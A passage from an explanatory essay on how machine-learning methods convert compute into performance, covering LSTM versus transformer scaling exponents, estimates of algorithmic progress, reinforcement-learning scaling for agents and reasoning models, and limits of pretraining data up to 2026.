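h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

Here g is new content, computed from the current token and the previous output. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the same two inputs. They set how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on.

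Bengio and colleagues had shown that a simple recurrent network can protect a stored bit only by damping disturbances, which also shrinks the gradient. An LSTM can instead keep its forget gate f close to 1, which leaves the cell almost undamped, and close its input gate i to keep noise out. An error signal travelling back along the cell is then multiplied only by f at each step, so with f = 0.99, 37 per cent of the signal is left after 100 steps.

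But the gates for token 500 depend on the output for token 499, so the computer has to process the text in order. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, backpropagation has to go through the same steps in reverse order, so training time grows with the length of the sequence however many processors are available.

### All tokens together

Some recurrent networks already had an extra component called attention, which let them look back at any earlier token. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers, with another list added to mark its position. Each layer multiplies this by three trained tables to get a query, a key and a value, and then computes

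output = softmax(query · keys / √d) × values

where d is the length of a query. The dot products score how relevant every other token is to this one, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores small, because large ones would push softmax into a flat region where the gradient nearly vanishes.

Suppose a model has to continue "the keys to the cabinet". If "keys" scores 3, "cabinet" 1 and the other three words 0, the weights are 0.78 for "keys", 0.11 for "cabinet" and 0.04 for each of the others. The output is mostly the value for "keys", which helps the model choose "are" over "is". When a transformer learns to predict the next token, it gives all later tokens a weight of zero so that it can't use them to make the prediction.

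Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, then passes every position through the same small network of ReLUs, with shortcuts like those in a ResNet. No position's output depends on another position's output from the same layer, and during training the whole text is known in advance, so the computer can process all the tokens at once.

### Busy chips and better learning

The transformer has two advantages over the LSTM, and they affect the returns to compute differently. First, it keeps parallel hardware busy. The table is based on Vaswani and colleagues' comparison and leaves out constant factors. In it, n is the number of tokens in the sequence, and d is now the length of the list that represents each token.

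| | Steps that must run in order | Arithmetic per layer | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer | n | n · d² | n |
| Attention layer | 1 | n² · d | 1 |

With 50 tokens, each represented by a vector of d = 512 numbers, an attention layer takes about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer. With 8,192 tokens it takes 16 times as much, but the computer can still do all of it in parallel. An engineer can keep a chip busy with an LSTM by processing many texts at once, but long texts soon fill the memory. Attention's parallelism lets a developer fit more operations into a few weeks, but it doesn't change how much a network learns from each one.

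Transformers also learn more per operation. A recurrent network has to retain a fact from 500 tokens back through 500 updates of a fixed-size cell, while attention can reach it in one step. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on texts of 1,024 tokens and compared them with transformers that had the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did but were worse on later ones, as the difference in the number of steps would suggest.

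The original translation results combine the two advantages. In English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU after 12 hours on eight GPUs, while Google's LSTM system scored 24.6 with seven times the compute. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the speed of the chips, so the time chips spent waiting for the previous token counted as compute. To isolate the learning advantage, researchers have to count the arithmetic operations actually performed.

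### A gain that depends on scale

The usual measure of a better method is its compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and the new one reaches it with C/f(C). Then f(C) is the gain. People often quote it as a single number, but it can change with C. If each method's reducible loss follows a power law, with exponent a for the old method and b for the new one, then

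f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is the same at every scale if the old and new curves have equal exponents, and it grows with scale if the new curve is steeper.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured such exponents for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They trained three designs on the same web text: a one-layer LSTM, a transformer much like the 2017 original, and a modern transformer. The LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters, and the transformers between 1.6 and 29 million. The team subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

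| Design | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times as much |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By these fits, each further halving of the reducible loss multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18.

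Improvements to transformers after 2017 hardly changed the slope. The team reversed four of them in the older design: the activation function, the normalisation, the way of marking positions and the step-size schedule. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a saving of 3.55 times, but the measured saving was only 1.33 times. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Changing the optimiser also left the slope much the same.

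The team then extended the curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, which it estimated at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the gains multiply, the table shows each gain's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
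| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The changes whose value depends on scale therefore account for 88 per cent of the log gain. The last group includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. So most of the measured progress was available only to developers who also had much more compute.

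### Progress compared with what?

An earlier and better-known estimate is much larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to these results, changing it only so that each parameter and each training token counted for more in every later year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14. An extrapolation they called "naive" gave a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. They warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain that large, and that some innovations might do little at small scale.

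The MIT total is 6.5 times smaller, but the difference in how the two studies explain the progress matters more. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2 times (range 3.3 to 45.7), about a fifth of their total log gain, while the MIT study attributes nearly three quarters of its total to the transformer. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. Later models also used more compute, so if transformers improve faster with scale, the formula could count some of that benefit as general progress over time. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change, but these fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from their data which version is right.

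When curves have different slopes, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, inventing nothing new but using 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the growth rate the MIT team used. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because each larger model is further ahead of an LSTM of equal compute. But the model is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer every year, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Both calculations are correct, but a fast rate against an old baseline doesn't mean that current methods are improving, and projecting that rate forward assumes that compute will keep growing.

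### How far to trust the exponents

The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the MIT experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, and the 2023 figure is for some 65,000 times as much compute. The models were also poor, since the total loss of 5.3 at which the team measured the 7.9-fold gain is equivalent to guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

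Small errors in slope produce large errors in the total gain over such a distance. When the team changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. That range includes Ho's 22,000, so the two totals are compatible. The share due to scale-dependent changes varied less and was a majority in each case.

The LSTM's exponent is the less certain of the two. The team adjusted the step size for every design and model size, but took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the dispute between Kaplan and Hoffmann showed that poor settings in small models can change the slope of the whole curve. The team also tested two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse and had a shallower slope. Limited context could bias the result in either direction. The training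 texts were only 128 tokens long, so attention had little distant context to use, which favours the LSTM. But the LSTM's error signals went back only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer links.

Research on speech provides independent support. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks at Amazon to predict the next moments of recorded voice commands. The exponent for compute was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving the reducible loss took 64 times the compute with LSTMs and 34 times with transformers. The LSTMs had several layers with shortcuts between them, which answers part of the objection to the MIT baseline. They did better than transformers at small sizes, and both loss curves approached the same floor.

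### Evidence that the slope stays the same

Hestness and colleagues found that network design hardly affects the slope, but for text they compared only LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which are both recurrent designs, and tested no transformers. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs, including a transformer and a hybrid with an LSTM in place of the half that writes the translation. The same exponent fitted both, so the weaker design would need a fixed multiple of the data to match the stronger one at any loss. But half of the hybrid was still a transformer, and the team cautioned that the finding might not hold for very different architectures.

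Both studies also measured the slope against data, which can stay the same while the slope against compute changes. In Hoffmann's formula, the reducible loss is A/N^α + B/D^β, and the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β) when compute is split optimally between parameters (N) and data (D). A design that makes poorer use of extra parameters has a lower α, and so a flatter compute curve, even if β is unchanged. In a mild example from Hestness's results, LSTMs with two and four layers had the same slope against data, but the best model size grew faster with the amount of data, n, for four layers, as n^0.78 instead of n^0.69. Halving the loss would take about 130 million times the compute instead of 50 million. These studies are good evidence that many design changes don't affect the data exponent, but they don't contradict the MIT result.

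Newer recurrent networks are a stronger challenge to the idea that attention itself made the curve steeper. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest run took 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far more than the MIT experiments used. xLSTM had the lower loss at every amount of compute. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for transformers. The team fitted both without a floor, so they can be compared with each other but not with the MIT figures.

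The xLSTM models can train in parallel because their update is linear. If c(t) = f · c(t−1) + u, and f and u don't depend on the previous output, two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

c(t) = (f₂ · f₁) · c(t−2) + (f₂ · u₁ + u₂)

A computer can merge updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 tokens in ten rounds instead of 1,024. In practice, xLSTM splits text into blocks and processes each block's tokens in parallel. The amount of arithmetic also grows only in proportion to the length of the text, which leaves compute for a larger model. Beck and colleagues used texts of 8,192 tokens in most runs, and xLSTM's advantage grew with length. Some of them, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, but they have published their code and data.

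Even the older, nonlinear recurrence may not be a lasting disadvantage. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train such networks in parallel and reports that classical designs trained this way perform competitively with modern ones. If that holds across scales, the LSTM's flatter curve in the MIT study can't be due to recurrence alone.

Like a transformer, xLSTM alternates layers that combine information across tokens with layers that process each token separately. The MIT team's single-layer LSTM had no such structure, so the steeper slope may come from how the layers are stacked and not from attention. Training a well-tuned 2017-style LSTM with 10^20 FLOP would be a much better test than extending the curves from small models. By the MIT fits, that LSTM should do no better than a modern transformer trained with about 10^18 FLOP. The test would need about 1/3,000 of the compute that Beck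 and colleagues used for their whole study.

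## Reinforcement learning and reasoning, 2013 to 2026: the same change in a second field

LSTMs and transformers usually learn from text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, a program has no such examples, so it learns from the results of its own actions. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and sometimes receives a reward. Training makes the actions that lead to rewards more likely.

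In 2013 DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the screen image. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Nobody can supply the true values, so the method computes its targets partly from the network's own estimates:

target = reward + γ · (highest Q in the next situation)

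The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Training reduces the squared difference between each estimate and its target.

Networks trained on labelled images had reached 152 layers by 2015. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) reports that most reinforcement learning papers still used networks with about two to five layers a decade later. Researchers had tried larger networks, but these were hard to train and often performed worse.

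### Why larger networks often did worse

One reason is that the training targets change as the agent improves. Early in training, the network learns how much reward a poor agent can expect, and those values later become wrong. A larger network can fit the early, noisy targets more closely, and may then have trouble fitting the later ones.

Errors also build up over long tasks. Suppose four actions are all worth 10, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the four estimates will average about 11, and the formula passes this overestimate back to the previous situation. If every step adds 0.1 to the error and there is no discounting, the estimate 500 steps before the end of the game is 50 too high.

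Rewards can also be very rare. If a game gives its only reward after 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until its first success, every reward is zero, so a bigger network only learns to predict zero more accurately.

### What had to change

In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues changed only how the network learns its targets. They divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the network to give each bin a probability, as if it were classifying an image. The estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. With bins at 7 and 8, a target of 7.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 for bin 7 and 0.3 for bin 8. The version that worked best spreads the target over about six neighbouring bins.

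With squared error, a target that differs from the network's output by 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as one that differs by 1. With classification, the gradient for each bin's score is the difference between two probabilities, so its size can't exceed 1. This fits the team's tests, in which classification worked better with noisy and changing targets.

| Task | Network | Improvement over squared error |
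|---|---|---|
| Atari, one game at a time | mixture of experts | 30% |
| Atari, many games at once | 101-layer ResNet | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle, a word-guessing game | transformer | 40% |
| Chess without looking ahead | transformer, 270 million parameters | 70%, measured by the gap to the program that taught it |
| Robot arm tasks | transformer | 67% |

The percentages measure different things, but classification helped in every case and took little or no extra compute.

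For tasks such as walking, where an action can be any combination of joint movements, the usual method trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. In 2024 Michal Nauman and colleagues found that a much larger critic improved performance if they strongly limited how large its weights and signals could grow during training, a technique called regularisation. Their method beat the leading alternatives across 40 simulated control tasks.

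*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) addressed the build-up of errors. Its experiments used fixed records of past attempts, with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual, on tasks such as steering a simulated human body through a giant maze. Many existing methods still levelled off well below the best possible performance. Shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which errors can build up, helped substantially. One way to shorten it is to add up the actual rewards over, say, 50 steps before using an estimate. An estimate 500 steps from the end then depends on a chain of 10 later estimates instead of 500, and the error in the earlier example falls from 50 to 1. The drawback is that the 50 recorded steps may include decisions that a better agent would avoid.

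Wang and Bortkiewicz trained an agent to reach any goal it is given, without using rewards. Its network learns to distinguish situations that followed an action from situations taken from other attempts, so every attempt provides training examples, even if it misses the goal. Using this method and shortcuts like those in a ResNet, they increased the network's depth to as many as 1,024 layers. Performance on simulated movement and object-handling tasks rose by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper networks also learned new kinds of behaviour.

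These changes all gave the network steadier or more plentiful targets, which made the problem more like ordinary learning from labelled examples. Residual connections had made a similar difference in image recognition. But the reinforcement-learning studies report gains on particular tasks, mostly in simulation, and don't give a formula for predicting the effect of ten times as much compute.

### Training on answers that a program can check

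A pretrained language model is a much better starting point for reinforcement learning, because it can already solve some problems. Developers give it tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
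3. The program subtracts the average reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in answers with negative scores less likely.

This method doesn't use a network to estimate values, so errors can't build up along a chain of estimates. Rare rewards are still a problem, because if all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries would get a useful signal from only about one problem in 625. The method therefore depends on pretraining to make success reasonably common.

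Models trained this way can also make good use of more compute at run time, when they answer a question. Writing 100 times as many tokens of reasoning takes at least 100 times the compute. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known model of this type. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rose linearly with the logarithm of run-time compute. Its successor, o3, used about ten times as much compute for both training and reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports the same "more compute = better performance" trend in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

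Much of the progress since then has depended on written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long a task, timed by how long it takes people, models can complete without writing any reasoning. That length has doubled about once a year, compared with every few months when models write out their reasoning.

### The S-shaped curve

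Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to make the results of this training predictable. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. They tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 answers to each. The share of correct answers R followed an S-shaped curve as training compute C increased:

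R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the team's best recipe, A was 0.61 and B was about 2.

The next table compares this curve with a power law whose exponent is 0.178, the value Pearce and Song calculated for pretraining. Each column shows how much of the possible improvement remains.

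| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | S-curve with B = 2 | Power law, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

On the S-curve, nearly all of the gain comes within a hundredfold increase in compute, whereas on the power law every tenfold increase removes another third of what is left. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the set of problems fixed, while the pretraining law applies when both model and data grow. Hestness's speech networks also levelled off when their size stayed fixed. The share of correct answers also can't exceed 1, but that limit doesn't explain a ceiling as low as 0.61.

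What matters, then, is whether developers can raise the ceiling. The team first changed one choice at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss formula (CISPO instead of DAPO) | much higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per training step | higher ceiling, slower start |
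| A larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Less idle time between writing answers and training on them | similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| A different way of normalising rewards | little difference |

Numerical precision matters because one program generates the answers and another trains on them, and small rounding differences lead the two to compute different probabilities for the same token. The loss formula uses the ratio of these probabilities to correct for answers that come from a slightly older version of the model. When a token's ratio gets too large, DAPO can ignore the token, while CISPO limits the ratio but still uses the token for training.

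The results were less clear when the team started from the complete recipe and undid one choice at a time. Most versions then had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B, the measure of speed, from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A, the ceiling. This is probably because several of the choices prevent the same instability, so the recipe still works without any one of them. There is better evidence that longer answers, larger batches and larger models raise the ceiling, because the team tested these within the complete recipe. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

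Because longer answers and larger batches do worse at first, a researcher with little compute could easily reject them.

Khatri and colleagues also tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and extending it to 100,000. The actual results stayed close to the curve. This test only doubled the compute, whereas OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) were very reliable up to twice the compute in maths, but less reliable in coding and planning.

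The same paper compared the S-curve with a formula in which each doubling of compute adds a constant amount to the score, with no ceiling. Both fitted the training results almost perfectly, because most runs end well before the plateau. A good fit to the S-curve is therefore usually weak evidence about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one within reach.

### GPT-4o and o3

The best public example of what reinforcement learning added comes from two OpenAI models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.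 The figures below are from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well after pretraining, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150. GPT-4.5, a much larger model with far less reinforcement learning, predicted text clearly better but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern. They predict text nearly equally well but score 130, 133 and 140.

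The 22 points reflect more than reinforcement learning, because o3 also uses much more compute for each answer, and other parts of its training probably changed too. But better pretraining can't explain them.

The effect also appears in the pace of the whole field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40 per cent that October. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested several trends on four measures. On three of them, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

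These three measures mostly cover maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the speed-up may be much smaller for work that is hard to check. The fourth measure allows only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The timing also differed between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up later, roughly doubling its pace in late 2025. Many people attributed this later speedup to AI systems helping with research, but it could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, delayed at Anthropic.

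### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks these gains were real but hard to repeat. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times the run-time compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. *How well does RL scale*, a web version of the essay, explains how he read this from OpenAI's charts. For o1, 100 times the training compute raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent. From the start of o1's training to the end of o3's, 10,000 times the compute raised it from about 26 to 88 per cent. That is roughly 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase, about half the gain from run-time compute.

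Such increases were feasible because reinforcement learning initially used little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

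His comparison understates the effect of reinforcement learning, which also teaches a model to reason usefully at length. Without it, 100 times the run-time compute would probably bring much less improvement. AIME is also a narrow measure, because a model that scores 88 per cent has little room left to improve on it but may still improve a great deal on harder problems. The charts also cover only one company's methods at one time. Khatri's experiments showed that a better training recipe or a larger model can reach the same score with much less compute.

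The evidence from 2026 supports Ord's estimate of the curve's shape. The formula without a ceiling in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has the same form, where each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. Ward and colleagues' results also fit his view that progress would rely on longer reasoning.

So far, he has been less right about the consequences, because progress has not slowed. One reason may be that developers found better methods instead of just buying more compute. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. But reinforcement learning can't explain all of the year's progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026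 than before.

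## Pretraining, 2022 to 2026: has a shortage of data ended the gains?

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster after two years in which many researchers thought pretraining could not improve models much further. They worried mainly about running out of training text. In Hoffmann's formula, a larger model reduces only the part of the loss that comes from limited size. If the amount of text stops growing, the part that comes from limited data remains, and past some point extra compute would barely improve a language model.

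### How much text there is

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for some repetition. Epoch AI expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

How soon the stock runs out depends on how developers use it. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, well over a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. But frontier developers train smaller models on more text to save on running costs, using up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Hoffmann's ratio, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). At 2,000 tokens per parameter,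 a model with only 150 billion parameters would use up the whole stock, and training it would take 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.5.

So a developer who runs short of text can still benefit from more compute by going back to larger models, though each answer then costs more.

### Reading the same text again

Another option is to train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how well this works in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over the text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass was worth less than the one before. Their formula for the value of k passes, counted in multiples of the original text, is

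value = 1 + R · (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/R))

where R is about 15.4.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

Going from 40 passes to 100 takes two and a half times the compute and adds about as much as one pass over the same amount of new text. Under this formula, no number of passes is worth more than a single pass over 16.4 times as much new text. In practice, many passes can make a large model worse, because it starts to memorise the text and its test loss rises. The formula doesn't allow for this.

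### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text to train models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size Hoffmann's ratio would suggest. With the usual settings, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually raised the test loss, as Geman and colleagues would have predicted in 1992.

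The team then increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. A weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so it is harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The best setting was about 30 times stronger than normal. At that setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following a power law with a floor. This floor is an estimate of the loss a single model of unlimited size could reach with those 200 million tokens.

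They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging has a floor too, for the same reason that the variance formula for random forests has one, but here it was lower than the floor for a single model.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Fitted floor of the test loss |
|---|---|
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
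| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ordinary training run would need about 5.2 times as much text to match the last figure. Running a huge group of models for every user would be impractical, but one small model trained to imitate a group eight times its size kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

These results weaken the argument that fixed data makes compute useless. Kim and colleagues found that each training method had a floor below which more compute could not lower the loss, but that better methods had lower floors. If model size and text grow in step, 5.2 times the text supports about 27 times the compute, or roughly two years of growth at the recent pace. It is uncertain whether frontier developers could gain as much, because the floors are extrapolated from a few models and the experiment used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of Epoch AI's estimated stock.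 The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the trend suggested that the saving would persist.

### Better text and artificial text

Developers can also get more out of the text they have by choosing it more carefully. Patel and Han compared the gains from better data and better models by pairing training recipes with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent.

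The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on the whole web, and some use a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han warn that such filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also shrinks the collection, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. They cite 2026 research in which training on a larger collection of lower average quality worked better than repeating a strictly filtered one so many times.

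They also suspect that better model designs helped mainly by making larger runs possible, not by saving compute. A test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit, so the factor of 3.7 probably understates what the designs contributed.

Besides filtering existing text, developers can use models to produce more, most simply by rewriting what they have. In a 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared three ways of teaching a model facts from the same material. A model answered 24 per cent of factual test questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27 per cent after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 29 per cent after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. The rewrites contain no new facts, but they make it harder to memorise the exact wording, just as the distorted digits that Cireşan and colleagues used made it harder to memorise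 the exact images.

Training on artificial text also has risks. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that rare patterns gradually disappear when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output. That would be a serious loss if rare patterns make up most of what large models still have to learn, as Zou and colleagues suppose. Keeping the original text in the training data helps, and so does checking the artificial text. Training on programs that have passed their tests, or on proofs that a computer has verified, can make a model more reliable than the one that wrote them.

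Patel and Han say big companies clearly use synthetic text widely, but did not test how far it can extend a training dataset. If it can't extend one far, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think synthetic text will fall short.

### The claim that pretraining had ended

By late 2024 several people thought the stall had already come. In November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. At a conference that December, Sutskever said pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers keep getting better but there is only one internet. GPT-4.5 came out two months later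 and disappointed many users.

Outsiders could not check the claim until Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. 虎嗅网's Chinese news report *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) gives his figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first model to solve a series of open problems in mathematics. 自由時報's Taiwanese news report *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the figure for an unreleased model. The last column gives the perplexity, calculated from the loss.

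| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity (equally likely tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.90 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| First to solve a string of open maths problems (2026) | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model (2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 |

On the day Pachocki's figures appeared, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving and had just become boring next to reinforcement learning. Pretraining did keep improving in 2026, but the figures for earlier years fit the sceptics better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's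 larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from work done after pretraining.

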